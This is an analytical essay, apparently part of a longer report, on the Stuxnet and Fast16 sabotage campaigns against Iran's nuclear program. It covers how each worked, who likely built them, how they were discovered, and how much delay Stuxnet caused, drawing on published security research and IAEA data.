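Langner found that the speed attack used a simpler method than this recording, although many accounts of Stuxnet say it used the recording too. It paused the plant's control program, so the controller stopped updating the speeds in its memory. Any screen that took its figures from the controller would have gone on showing the last normal values. Rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, so a frozen speed looked right, though a frozen pressure reading might have looked odd. Symantec found that Stuxnet also showed engineers a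 clean copy of the controller's program if they inspected it from an infected computer.

These tricks only fooled people who relied on the screens. Langner thinks staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the speed attack if they had taken off their ear protection, because 164 centrifuges were slowing from 63,000 turns a minute to 120 and then speeding up again. Pausing a control program for up to an hour was also crude, and an experienced engineer who suspected a problem with the rotor speeds would eventually have noticed it.

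### Why the damage was slow

Stuxnet left the centrifuges it controlled alone more than 99.9% of the time. Langner argues that destroying all the working ones at once would have delayed Iran no longer than breaking them gradually, because Iran could replace them. By his count, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in stock. Pakistan lost some 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still built nuclear weapons.

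A sudden disaster would also have revealed the attack to Iran. Slow breakage left the engineers to suspect bad parts, bad assembly or their own incompetence. Schneier explained at the time in *Stuxnet News* that short changes of speed spread over months cause intermittent faults, which are much harder to diagnose. The speed attack also left the cascades' protection system working, although the attackers already had code that could disable it. The system could still isolate broken centrifuges before they harmed the rest, which is hard to explain if the attackers wanted as much destruction as possible.

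An example with invented numbers shows how much a saboteur can hide this way. Suppose 50 centrifuges break by chance in an average month. The monthly total will usually vary by about √50, or 7. If sabotage breaks 10 more, the engineers see 60 and think they have had a bad month, whereas 500 more would start an investigation at once. After a year, though, the engineers have lost 720 centrifuges instead of 600, and chance alone would usually explain a difference of only about 25. Anyone who kept good records would know by then that something was wrong. In the long run the saboteur therefore has to hide the cause of the breakage, and the false readings were essential for that.

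The later version of Stuxnet seems less like the work of a patient, careful saboteur, because it was simpler, easier to notice, and able to spread by itself between computers. Langner speculates that some of the people behind it had stopped worrying about discovery because they saw a benefit in showing the world what such a weapon could do. He also offers a more ordinary explanation, that the attackers could no longer get the worm directly to the right computers. That explanation fits the 2024 Dutch account, because the engineer named there as the courier died in January 2009, about five months before the attackers built the new version. The timing may be a coincidence, but the explanation requires less guesswork about motives.

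### How Fast16 came to light

Researchers first learned the name Fast16 in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. One tool included a list of files that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into, to help them recognize other governments' malware and avoid clashing with it. The guidance for Fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on."

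The journalist Kim Zetter reports in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that somebody, perhaps a member of the Shadow Brokers, uploaded a copy of the malware to a public virus-scanning site in October 2017. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne found it there in 2019. He tried for years to work out what it did, without success until he and an independent researcher, Vitaly Kamluk, used AI to analyze it.

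SentinelOne's *fast16* (April 2026) describes malware that looked for certain programs that do high-precision calculations and altered their results. When the researchers compared its search patterns with old software, the best matches were three engineering packages: LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, which engineers use for buildings; and MOHID, which models water. The malware also spread to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who doubted a result and reran the calculation on another machine on the network would get the same wrong answer.

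SentinelOne could not tell what the calculations were for, so some early interpretations were alarming. *Fast16 Malware* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news report that the false results might lead to anything from bad research to "catastrophic damage to real-world equipment".

### Lowering the pressure in a simulated bomb

In May, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) reported that the malware interfered with LS-DYNA and a similar program called AUTODYN only when they were simulating high explosives. The density of the simulated material also had to exceed 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and according to Symantec only the shock of an implosion bomb can compress it to 30. In such a bomb, explosives arranged around a uranium core compress it until a chain reaction can grow out of control, a state called supercriticality. Designers simulate the implosion to check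 whether their explosives will compress the core enough.

Above that density, Fast16 lowered the pressure that the program calculated for the uranium. In most of its variants the reduction began at nothing and grew as the density rose. If it grew in a straight line, as Symantec's description implies, then

reported pressure = true pressure × [1 − (1 − m)(d − 30)/(D − 30)]

where d is the current density and m is the fraction that would remain at some higher density D. The simulation did not have to reach D, which only fixed how steep the reduction was. In the LS-DYNA variant m was 1% and D was 60. The AUTODYN variants used different values for different versions of the program.

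| Simulated density (g/cm³) | LS-DYNA | AUTODYN, mildest | AUTODYN, steepest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 31 | 97% | 98% | 91% |
| 33 | 90% | 94% | 73% |
| 36 | 80% | 88% | 46% |

*Share of the true pressure left after tampering, calculated from Symantec's figures.*

The gradual start kept a sudden drop from appearing on the engineers' graphs. David Albright, the physicist who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zetter that a reduction of 1–5% would probably not have looked unusual. On the LS-DYNA figures, the reduction stays within that range up to a density of about 31.5.

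Albright and the Symantec researchers think the engineers would have concluded that their design had failed to reach supercriticality. They might then have added explosives or changed their equations, run the simulation again, and got another disappointing result. Albright doubts that the false figures would have led anyone to build a device that exploded unexpectedly. He expects the team would have wasted time and money, lost confidence, and perhaps quarreled over a problem that did not exist.

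The usual account, in which the tampering made good designs appear to fail, is plausible but unproven. The program uses the pressure to calculate how strongly the uranium resists compression in the next instant, so lowering the pressure makes the simulated metal easier to compress. When Symantec tested the tampering on a compression to 33 grams per cubic centimeter, the simulated uranium ended up denser than it should have been. An engineer might therefore have seen pressure that was too low and density that was too high. Symantec leaves open whether users would have read the results as a failure, a false success or a software fault, and notes that an expert might have spotted the inconsistencies.

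### Following the engineers from version to version

Fast16 had to recognize each version of the simulation software separately, and it contained tailored instructions for up to ten of them. At least once, its makers seem to have added support for an older version after covering a newer one.

Symantec suggests that the engineers noticed something odd, blamed the new software and went back to the old version, which the attackers then targeted. Vikram Thakur, the company's technical director, told Zetter that the additions seemed to track what the engineers were using at the time, so someone inside the program may have been sending the attackers regular intelligence.

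This inference is clever, but the evidence is thin, and Symantec itself calls it anecdotal. It assumes that the attackers wrote the instructions in the order they appear in the code. The attackers might also have added an old version simply because they had just obtained a copy. But if Symantec is right, Fast16 was in use well before August 2005, because the only known copy dates from that month and already contains all of these instructions. It would also mean that the engineers sometimes noticed the effects of the tampering but blamed the wrong thing.

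### The case that Iran was the target

Albright bases his case on the timing, the access the attackers needed, and the focus on uranium. North Korea's weapons program at the time relied mainly on plutonium, and the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007 would have produced plutonium too. Iran's Amad Project, by contrast, was working on an implosion bomb with a weapon-grade uranium core, according to *Shock Wave Generator for Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright and Heinonen, 2019), which draws on Iranian documents that Israel seized in 2018. Those documents include a video of a simulated implosion, the same kind of calculation that Fast16 looked for. Albright also says academic publications show that both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN were used in Iran during the period.

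Some of the other evidence is weaker. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) found many recent Iranian studies that used computer modeling relevant to nuclear weapons, and thought they probably violated the 2015 nuclear deal. The studies show that Iran has the skills and the interest, but not what its engineers were running in 2005.

The IAEA later concluded that Iran's organized weapons effort ended in late 2003, almost two years before the date of the known copy of Fast16. Albright argues that Western intelligence agencies still believed in 2005 that the program was active, and that a much smaller effort did continue, using computer simulations but no physical tests. If so, corrupting the simulations would have been especially useful, because the engineers had little else to check their designs against. The IAEA dated some of Iran's computer modeling to 2005–2009, which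 supports Albright's claim that this work continued.

Iran is by far the most likely target. Zetter writes that nuclear experts are certain of it, but Albright himself says he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria.

### Who made it, and whether it worked

No government has admitted to making Fast16. The leaked list shows that the NSA knew of it and told its operators to leave it alone. The list also covered other countries' malware, so this does not prove that the NSA wrote Fast16, but the breezy wording sounds more like a note about a friendly operation than a warning about a rival's. SentinelOne also found traces of programming habits from older Unix systems, which suggest experienced engineers from a government or military background. Schneier thought the malware was "probably US in origin", while Zetter suggests the United States, Israel or another ally. The public evidence points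 toward these countries but does not really distinguish between them.

Even less is known about Fast16's effect. Zetter takes the entry in the NSA's list as a sign that Fast16 was in real use, which seems reasonable, but no victim has come forward and no document describes a ruined simulation. Albright thinks it "could have been very disruptive". The IAEA called Iran's modeling after 2005 incomplete and fragmented, but a small group with little money might have produced fragmentary work without sabotage. If Iran had already stopped its organized weapons effort in 2003, Fast16 may also have slowed work that was not going to produce a bomb soon anyway.

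### Which came first

Fast16 predates Stuxnet by much less than the five years or more that SentinelOne gives. That figure is right only if one counts from 2005, when Fast16's makers built the known copy, to 2010, when researchers discovered Stuxnet, which had been built earlier.

Fast16's makers built its main components between June and August 2005. On November 3, 2005, someone registered the internet addresses that Stuxnet would later use to contact its operators. Zetter reports that a test in the United States in early 2006 showed that Stuxnet could work, that President Bush then authorized the operation, and that the developers updated the code that May. The worm reached Natanz in the fall of 2007, and a copy turned up on a virus-scanning site that November.

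Fast16 was ready about two years before Stuxnet went into action, but people were preparing both at about the same time. If the same governments were behind them, they were probably two parts of one campaign. Stuxnet slowed uranium enrichment, and Fast16 slowed the design of a bomb that could use the enriched uranium.

### Breaking machines and corrupting calculations

Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges and used false readings to make them look healthy as they failed, so that engineers would not intervene in time. Fast16, if Albright is right, only falsified results, making a sound design look as if it were failing so that engineers would keep trying to repair it.

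Broken centrifuges leave evidence because Iran had to remove and replace them, and international inspectors could count the machines. A wasted month of simulation leaves no such trace, which helps keep the sabotage secret but also makes it hard for the saboteur to know whether it is working. The attackers would have needed a source among the engineers, or access to their computers, to find out. Researchers identified Stuxnet within three years of its arrival at Natanz, but the first public explanation of what Fast16 did came about 21 years after it was built.

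Corrupting calculations also works only if the victim has no good independent check. American weapons designers can compare a simulation with data from hundreds of past nuclear tests, but Iran had never tested a bomb. An isolated computer with a clean copy of the software could still have exposed Fast16 in an afternoon, but in 2005, as Thakur pointed out, people mostly trusted their computers. SentinelOne sees Fast16 as a forerunner of attacks on other expensive, high-precision computing, which would now include training large AI models.

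To recover from Stuxnet, Iran had to replace the broken centrifuges as well as clean its controllers. Engineers who found Fast16 could have corrected a simulation by rerunning it on a clean machine. It would have been harder to work out which of their earlier decisions rested on false results, and whether they had abandoned a design that worked.

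## How much time Stuxnet bought

Stuxnet's delay is the gap between when Iran's program reached a given point and when it would have got there without the worm. UN inspectors recorded what Iran did, but what it would have done without Stuxnet is a guess, and the published guesses vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* reports that Kaspersky Lab, a security company, suggested the worm might have set Iran back five years or more. The researcher whose work the article describes thinks Stuxnet may have helped Iran.

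### A comparison with a program nobody saw

Stuxnet's effect is harder to estimate because many IR-1 centrifuges would have broken anyway. Albright and colleagues cite officials close to the IAEA who put normal failures at up to 10% a year. In late 2009 Iran was running two modules, blocks of 18 cascades each, with about 5,900 centrifuges in total. At 10% a year, roughly 150 of these would have broken every three months without any sabotage.

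It is also unclear which years to use as a baseline. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) notes that the valve attack was apparently active by late 2007, when Iran was still setting up its first module. If the attack was breaking centrifuges then, the failure rate that officials thought normal may already have included some sabotage. Comparing 2010 with 2008 would then understate Stuxnet's effect.

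Stuxnet could have cost Iran time in three ways:

- **Lost output:** broken centrifuges enrich no uranium until Iran replaces them.
- **Slower expansion:** Iran brings new centrifuges into service later because it is busy repairing or replacing old ones.
- **Lost confidence:** engineers who no longer trust the plant shut down centrifuges that still work.

Inspection data give a fair idea of how much output Iran lost. The other two effects are harder to judge because they depend on what Iran had planned and why its engineers held back, which inspectors could not see.

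### The thousand missing centrifuges

The usual figure for Stuxnet's damage is about 1,000 centrifuges, which Albright and colleagues inferred from the IAEA's quarterly reports. The IAEA did not publish a count of broken machines. It reported how many cascades were enriching, how many were under vacuum (usually spinning, but without gas), and how many Iran had disconnected. These are the totals for the first two modules, A24 and A26, with 164 centrifuges to a cascade:

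| Inspection date | Cascades enriching | Centrifuges in them | Cascades under vacuum | Cascades disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 12, 2009 | 28 | 4,592 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2, 2009 | 24 | 3,936 | 12 | 0 |
| January 31, 2010 | 23 | 3,772 | 2 | 11 |
| May 24, 2010 | 24 | 3,936 | 7 | 5 |
| August 28, 2010 | 23 | 3,772 | 6 | 6 |

Between November and the end of January, Iran disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in A26, a total of 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues concluded that about 1,000 had broken, over a tenth of the 8,692 Iran had installed at the peak. That is more than six times the number expected in three months at the normal failure rate, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation.

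But most of these centrifuges were probably not enriching uranium when they broke. Between November and the end of January, the number of cascades under vacuum in A26 fell from 12 to one, while the number enriching hardly changed. Iran had already stopped feeding gas to six of A26's cascades between June and November, presumably because something was going wrong. The breakage therefore did less to reduce Iran's current production than to remove centrifuges it might soon have used.

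*An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an extract from Zetter's book *Countdown to Zero Day*, describes inspectors at Natanz in January 2010 noticing that centrifuges were failing at an unprecedented rate. *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* (Warrick 2011) reports that IAEA cameras filmed workers hauling away many crates of broken equipment over six months from late 2009.

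Sanger also describes the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges, but dates it to the summer of 2010, just after the worm had escaped. His figure of 5,000 centrifuges spinning at the time fits the inspection data for May 2010, when 31 cascades were enriching or under vacuum. By late August the number of cascades had fallen only to 29, a drop of about 330 centrifuges. Iran could have lost and replaced 1,000 between the two inspections, but it seems more likely that Sanger's sources had the date wrong.

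### Was it Stuxnet?

The timing fits Stuxnet, since the attackers built the first version of the speed attack in June 2009. President Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". But the worm looked for two makes of frequency converter, the devices that set motor speed, and Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used them. Iran had bought converters from several foreign suppliers, and if it had installed enough of the other makes, the worm would never have attacked. Langner adds that outsiders do not know how many controllers the worm infected, and that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

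The speed attack may also have changed rotor speeds less than its settings suggest. At the rate written into the code, 15 minutes would have taken a rotor from 1,064 hertz to about 1,381, short of the worm's target of 1,410. Iran often ran its centrifuges at only 1,007 hertz to reduce the strain on them, and from there they would have reached about 1,324. The attempt to slow them almost to a standstill may have cut their speed by less than 200 hertz before it ended. The attack was still dangerous, because a rotor could have broken at one of its natural frequencies as it sped up, but the code alone does not prove that it destroyed large numbers of centrifuges.

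The main rival explanation is that Iran made or assembled A26's centrifuges badly. Albright and colleagues thought this possible but odd, because the older module, A24, ran fairly well and bad parts would not explain why A26 took so long to fail. Stuxnet probably caused a good part of the breakage, though the evidence is circumstantial.

### Production rose while centrifuges broke

Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, while the centrifuges were failing, and stayed up afterward. In *What Cyber Attack?*, Jones (2011) calculated from IAEA data that by February 2011 Iran was making about 90 kg of uranium enriched to 3.5% a month, 60% more than in 2009. Jones concluded that Western efforts to impede the program had failed. Iran's stockpile grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, according to a Cato Institute article.

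Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, made the fullest case that Stuxnet did not cause a large delay, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013). She judged the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and the 2009 version of the worm neither very effective nor well timed. The plant's performance had improved every year, including the period when Stuxnet is said to have damaged it.

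These figures suggest that Stuxnet did not cripple the plant, but they do not rule out a delay. By Jones's figures, Iran went from about 56 kg a month in 2009 to 90 kg in early 2011. If it would have reached 120 kg without Stuxnet, it was losing 30 kg a month even as its output grew. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Barzashka as conceding that "perhaps growth could have occurred at an even faster rate." It seems doubtful that Iran was getting as much from Natanz as it could have without the worm, since thousands of installed centrifuges were standing idle.

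There are also signs that the plant was running less efficiently. According to Albright and colleagues, Iran fed in more uranium for each kilogram of product after February 2010. The operators may have been pushing more gas through the remaining centrifuges, which yields more product but leaves more U-235 in the waste. But their institute later calculated that average output per centrifuge peaked in early 2010, perhaps because the machines that broke were the weakest ones.

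In November 2010 Iran briefly stopped all enrichment at Natanz without giving a reason. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, raised the possibility that Stuxnet was responsible. Iran may have been repairing damage or cleaning its computers. The stoppage was too short to show up in Jones's figures, in which production held steady for the six months to February 2011.

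The institute's February 2011 update, as quoted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, said that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010, used up spare centrifuges and slowed the plant's expansion, but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. These findings are consistent, because a plant can keep adding to its stockpile at a healthy rate while expanding more slowly. But a plant that expands later makes less uranium in the meantime, so the update was slightly overstated if it meant that the stockpile would have been no larger without the worm.

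The political scientist Jon Lindsay reached a similar view in a 2013 article, where he argued that Stuxnet showed how hard such attacks are even for strong states. He wrote that, at best, the worm "produced only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself" (quoted in the Cato Institute article). That can be right only if Iran recovered within months and its idle centrifuges were idle mostly for other reasons. But even a temporary slowdown causes a lasting delay. If a plant loses six weeks of output and then returns to its old rate, its stockpile stays six weeks behind.

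The skeptics' similar conclusions support each other less than they seem to, because Jones, Barzashka and Lindsay all relied on the same IAEA inspections. Lindsay also used the institute's analyses and Sanger's reporting. They agree fairly well about what Iran produced. Their dispute with the officials who claim a long delay is about what Iran would have produced without Stuxnet, and no inspection could settle that.

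### What the broken centrifuges would have produced

Suppose that Iran lost 1,000 centrifuges for six months, and that each would have done 0.8 SWU of enrichment work a year. The loss is

1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 400 SWU

If the plant would otherwise have produced 3,200 SWU a year, this is an eighth of a year's output, or about six and a half weeks.

The inputs hold up reasonably well. At 0.8 SWU apiece, 3,200 SWU is the work of 4,000 centrifuges, and from November 2009 to August 2010 Iran had between 3,772 and 3,936 in the cascades it was feeding. Those counts come from after the trouble started, however. If the 1,000 lost centrifuges would have run in addition to these, the full plant would have had about 4,900, and the delay shrinks to a little over five weeks. Jones puts the output of each centrifuge higher, at 0.89 SWU a year, but this makes no difference to the delay, because it raises the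 loss and the plant's total output in the same proportion. What matters is how much of the plant was missing and for how long:

delay = T × n/N

where n is the number of centrifuges missing, T is how long they were missing and N is how many the plant would otherwise have had running.

The weakest assumption is that Iran went without the 1,000 centrifuges for six months. Six cascades in A26 were still out of action in August 2010, and the IAEA did not report until November that Iran was feeding gas into about 1,000 more centrifuges than before. If Iran went without 1,000 centrifuges for a full year, the delay doubles to 13 weeks. The calculation also assumes that Iran would have been enriching with these centrifuges, but most of them had no gas in them when they broke.

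As a check, 400 SWU is enough to make about 110 kg of uranium enriched to 3.5% if the plant leaves 0.4% U-235 in its waste. At the rate Jones calculated for early 2011, Iran could make that much in five or six weeks.

Losing a year this way would have taken far more damage. Iran would have had to go without a quarter of the plant for four years, or the whole plant for one.

Slowing the growth of Iran's stockpile also did not necessarily delay a first bomb. By February 2011 Iran had about 2,200 kg of uranium enriched to 3.5%. Jones estimated that it could turn 1,520 kg of this, together with some uranium it had already enriched to 20%, into enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in about 65 days. Another 110 kg would not have shortened that time, because Iran already had more than it needed. The number of working centrifuges mattered more. If 1,000 of the 5,184 in Jones's calculation had been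 missing, the same job would have taken about 80 days. So if Iran had decided to rush for a bomb, the loss of 1,000 centrifuges would have given other states roughly two more weeks to respond.

### What a delay of a year or more would require

The estimated delay is longer only if Stuxnet also stopped Iran from expanding. The table below compares the number of cascades Iran was feeding at each inspection with the number it might have fed without the worm. The comparison is based on the assumptions that the actual number changed steadily between inspections and that Stuxnet caused the whole difference.

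| What Iran would have done without Stuxnet | Longest delay up to October 2011 |
|---|---|
| Kept feeding the 30 cascades it was feeding in June 2009 | About 3 months |
| Fed all 36 cascades in A24 and A26 by November 2009 | About 6 months |
| Also fed all 18 cascades in a third module, A28, by August 2010 | About 10 months |

The first row requires only the modest assumption that Iran would not have gone backward. The second is plausible because Iran had those cascades in place and under vacuum, and by October 2011 it was feeding about as many. But Iran might have been slow to use them for its own reasons.

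The third row is much more speculative. Iran had installed nearly all of A28 by November 2009, but by August 2010 it had not put any of the module's cascades under vacuum. Stuxnet could hardly have broken these centrifuges, since they were not spinning, but it could have delayed them indirectly. By the end of January 2010 Iran had removed all the centrifuges from one cascade in A28 and was removing them from another, perhaps to replace broken ones in A26.

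The engineers may also have been afraid to start more centrifuges while the old ones kept failing. Sanger's sources claimed that when a few broke, the Iranians would shut down the whole group of 164 to look for sabotage, and would cart away centrifuges that had seemed to be working well. If two or three broke and the Iranians shut down all 164 for a month, they would lose about as much output as if 27 had been out of service for six months. Whatever the attackers intended, the engineers' doubt about their own machines and work is the most believable way the worm could have caused a delay much longer than the breakage alone would explain.

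However, Iran had other reasons to leave centrifuges idle. The IR-1 was unreliable, sanctions had made the steel for its bellows scarce, and the operators may not have been able to run so many at once. In October 2011, more than a year after researchers had exposed Stuxnet, Iran was still not feeding uranium into about 2,000 of its installed centrifuges. Stuxnet probably does not explain all of that, since Iran knew about it by then. If Langner is right that Iran had about 5,000 centrifuges in stock in the summer of 2010, it was not short of replacements either.

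Even if Stuxnet caused everything in the third row, the delay was less than a year by October 2011. If Iran had stayed at its October 2011 level while the imagined plant ran all three modules, the delay would have reached a year in spring 2012 and 18 months not until autumn 2013.

### The officials' estimates

Sanger reported in June 2012 that the Obama administration internally estimated the setback at 18 months to two years. He did not explain how officials had reached that estimate, and some experts inside and outside the government doubted it. They pointed out that enrichment had steadily recovered and that Iran by then had enough uranium for five or more weapons if the material was enriched further.

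The officials may have known things that the inspectors did not. Sanger mentions intercepted Iranian communications, which might have revealed plans for a faster expansion that Iran then dropped. The estimate may also cover the whole campaign since 2008, including the valve attack, whose effect outsiders cannot measure. Or the officials may have compared Iran's progress with their own earlier forecasts. If those forecasts overestimated Iran's engineers, the sabotage would seem more effective than it was. The estimate also came from a government judging its own secret program. Without the method behind it, the figure deserves less weight than the inspection data, which do not support a delay that long.

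Some Israeli statements are even harder to turn into an estimate of the delay. In December 2010 Moshe Yaalon, Israel's deputy prime minister, said that Iran's difficulties had slowed its timeline and that the West had up to three years to stop it from making a bomb, according to a column in The Washington Post (2011). Yaalon was estimating the time left, and we would need to know what he would have said without the sabotage to work out how much time it had added. The column also mentions that Russia and other suppliers had stopped selling Iran nuclear technology, so the worm was not the only thing slowing Iran down.

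### Whether Stuxnet helped Iran

Barzashka goes further than the other skeptics and argues that Stuxnet may have been "of net benefit to Iran", if Iran wanted a bomb or at least the ability to build one. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013) summarizes Barzashka's argument that the attack revealed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden and may have led Iran to protect its plants better. Meanwhile, the rest of the world believed Iran had suffered a major setback, which let Iran make progress quietly. Barzashka also thinks the attack made a diplomatic solution harder.

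The point about security is reasonable, but tighter security helped Iran only if it prevented more damage than Stuxnet had done. Iran's nuclear sites were sabotaged again in later years, so the new precautions were far from complete. The claim that the world relaxed about Iran is weaker. Obama continued the cyberattacks after the worm escaped, and Sanger writes that they were his best hope of disrupting the program unless sanctions began to hurt more. His government does not seem to have thought it could stop worrying about Iran. On the available evidence, it seems more likely that Stuxnet caused a small delay than that it left Iran better off.

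Lindsay has since changed how he judges the operation. In his 2025 book *Age of Deception*, which Healey (2026) reviews in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, Lindsay treats Stuxnet as secret statecraft instead of warfare. On this view, Stuxnet gave the United States an option between war and doing nothing, dissuaded Israel from attacking and encouraged Iran to negotiate.

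Barzashka and Lindsay could both be right that the technical delay was short, but they disagree about the effects of the belief that it was long. Barzashka thinks this belief gave Iran room to work. In Lindsay's newer account, the operation made room for diplomacy by keeping Israel from bombing Iran. His account fits better with what American officials told Sanger about their motives, though those officials were not neutral. If Lindsay is right, the operation may have postponed a war for much longer than it delayed the centrifuges, but nobody can calculate that from inspection data.

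### The likely range

The public evidence best supports a delay of about one to six months in Iran's production of enriched uranium. The lower end counts only the lost output of about 1,000 centrifuges. The upper end assumes that Iran would otherwise have had its first two modules fully running by late 2009, and that Stuxnet was the main reason it did not. A delay of close to a year is possible if the worm also kept Iran from starting the third module, but there is little evidence that it did. A claim of 18 months to two years would require still more evidence.

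The true figure could also lie outside this range. If bad parts broke most of the centrifuges, Stuxnet may have barely delayed Iran. If the valve attack was quietly breaking centrifuges from late 2007, the total delay could be some months longer. Iran's maintenance records from those years would probably resolve much of this uncertainty, but Iran has not published them.

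## How the operation was discovered and what deniability remained

Iranian engineers replaced broken centrifuges for two years or more before they learned of the sabotage. At first they knew only that the machines were failing, as Sanger (2012) explained in *Obama's 'Secret Wars' Against America's Threats*. In the second half of 2010, security researchers published analyses of the worm responsible, Stuxnet, and by the summer of 2012 newspapers had named the United States and Israel as its sponsors. The operation was no longer clandestine, since Iran knew about the attack, and few people doubted who was behind it. But it remained covert in the legal sense, because neither government acknowledged its part.

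### From a crashing computer to a guilty plea

The version of Stuxnet that somebody uploaded to a virus-scanning site in 2007 drew no attention. According to Langner, it looked much like an ordinary project file for Siemens controllers, and its only oddity was a missing copyright notice. Later versions were far more conspicuous because they exploited four flaws that software makers did not yet know about. Attackers prize such flaws and rarely use several together. These versions also carried digital certificates stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, so that Windows would accept the worm as legitimate software.

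In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a little-known antivirus company in Belarus, found the worm while trying to work out why computers in Iran kept crashing and restarting. The journalist Brian Krebs wrote about it in July, and larger companies began to study it. By the end of September Symantec had counted more than 100,000 infected computers, about 60% of them in Iran. Its researchers were nervous about publishing their analysis, according to Rhysider, who hosts the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, because they realized they might be exposing some government's operation. They published anyway. Langner, who specializes in the security of industrial controllers, suggested publicly that September that the target was Iran's nuclear program. (Fast16, which spread only within local networks, escaped this kind of scrutiny for about 21 years.)

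Iran admitted the damage in stages. In September it acknowledged that the worm had attacked its computers, but it repeatedly denied any effect on the nuclear program, according to the BBC's *Iran says nuclear programme was hit by sabotage*. On November 23 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites well over a year earlier. The Institute for Science and International Security noted that this timing was consistent with the loss of about 1,000 centrifuges. It also fits the June 2009 date of the first version of the speed attack.

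Six days later President Ahmadinejad confirmed for the first time that malicious software had affected centrifuges. He refused to say whether the software was Stuxnet, according to *Ahmadinejad* (2010), a news report from Tehran. CBS News' *Iran Confirms Stuxnet Worm Halted Centrifuges* reports that Iran had previously said it found the worm before it could do any harm.

Sanger's June 2012 article reported details that no one could have learned from the code, including the operation's name and what officials had said in the White House. Republicans in Congress accused the White House of leaking secrets to help Obama win reelection. Obama told reporters that he had "zero tolerance" for such leaks and would not discuss "what are supposed to be classified items".

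The investigation that followed focused on General Cartwright, who had helped bring the idea to Bush and had since retired. In November 2012 he falsely told the FBI that he had not discussed classified information with Sanger, then corrected himself three days later. The case then stalled for years. In October 2016 he pleaded guilty to making false statements, and in January 2017 Obama pardoned him before the judge could sentence him.

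Cartwright's lawyers, Craig, Sloan and Gants (2017), argued in *Sentencing Memorandum on Behalf of James E. Cartwright* that he had been trying to keep secrets out of print. They had an obvious motive to say so, and prosecutors took a much harsher view of his conduct. But Sanger wrote to the court in his support. Sanger said he had already written much of his book when the White House advised him to interview Cartwright, and that Cartwright's warnings influenced what he left out. If so, the White House helped shape an account that it would neither confirm nor deny, and then investigated a man it had advised Sanger to interview.

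### An accident or an accepted risk?

Officials told Sanger that a coding error had exposed the operation. They said a new version of the worm spread to an engineer's computer while the computer was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer later connected the computer to the internet, the worm did not detect that it had left Natanz and began copying itself around the world.

Langner argues that this cannot be true. An infected controller held only the code that sabotaged the centrifuges, not the code that spread between computers, so it could not infect an engineer's laptop. The worm spread on USB sticks and between computers on the same network, rather than by trying random internet addresses as many worms do. A contractor could carry it from Natanz to another client, such as a cement plant, where other contractors would pick it up, and some of them would connect remotely to customers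 abroad. The worm also sent its makers the name and address of each infected computer. Langner concludes that they expected it to spread beyond Natanz and wanted to track it.

His point about controllers rules out one route, but the engineer's laptop could still have caught the worm from another computer at the plant. A better objection is that the worm probably did not start at Natanz. The attackers seem to have released the later versions at a handful of Iranian companies whose staff might carry them inside. In that case the worm was outside Natanz from the first day and could have spread without escaping from the plant.

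Langner suspects that some of the attackers had stopped worrying about discovery and even saw a benefit in it. He adds that Sanger easily found senior officials who were eager to boast. Their boasting is weak evidence of what the attackers wanted in 2009, because by 2012 the worm had been public for two years and officials had nothing to lose by taking credit for it.

In Zetter's simpler explanation, the worm had not been reaching the right machines, so the Israelis added more aggressive ways of spreading, apparently without telling the Americans, as she told Rhysider. Her claim about the Israelis matches what Biden and others said in the Situation Room, so it may come from the same American officials and deserves the same caution.

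The worm's code is more consistent with its makers accepting the risk of discovery than with an accidental escape or a wish for publicity. They limited how many other computers each infected machine could pass the worm to, and they programmed it to erase itself in June 2012. They probably wouldn't have done this if they had wanted researchers to find it. But anyone who releases a self-copying worm among contractors has to expect it to turn up elsewhere. There may also have been a coding error, but the worm could have spread without one.

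Stuxnet's makers had little control over it once it had spread. Langner found nothing in the code that would let them disable it on an infected controller, and in August 2010 Iran's national telecommunications provider cut the worm off from the servers its makers used to update it. When Obama asked that summer whether to shut the program down, he could decide only whether to deploy anything new.

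### Why the silence outlasted the secret

Iran could clean its computers once it knew about the worm, and could decide whom to punish once it was confident about who had sent it. An official admission would have told Iran very little it did not already believe, so it may seem odd that the US and Israel still refuse to make one.

According to Sanger, Obama worried that even a limited American acknowledgment of the operation would let other countries, terrorists or hackers justify their own attacks. The United States depended so heavily on computers that it had much to lose if such attacks came to seem normal. An admission would also have helped Iran argue that the United States had used force illegally.

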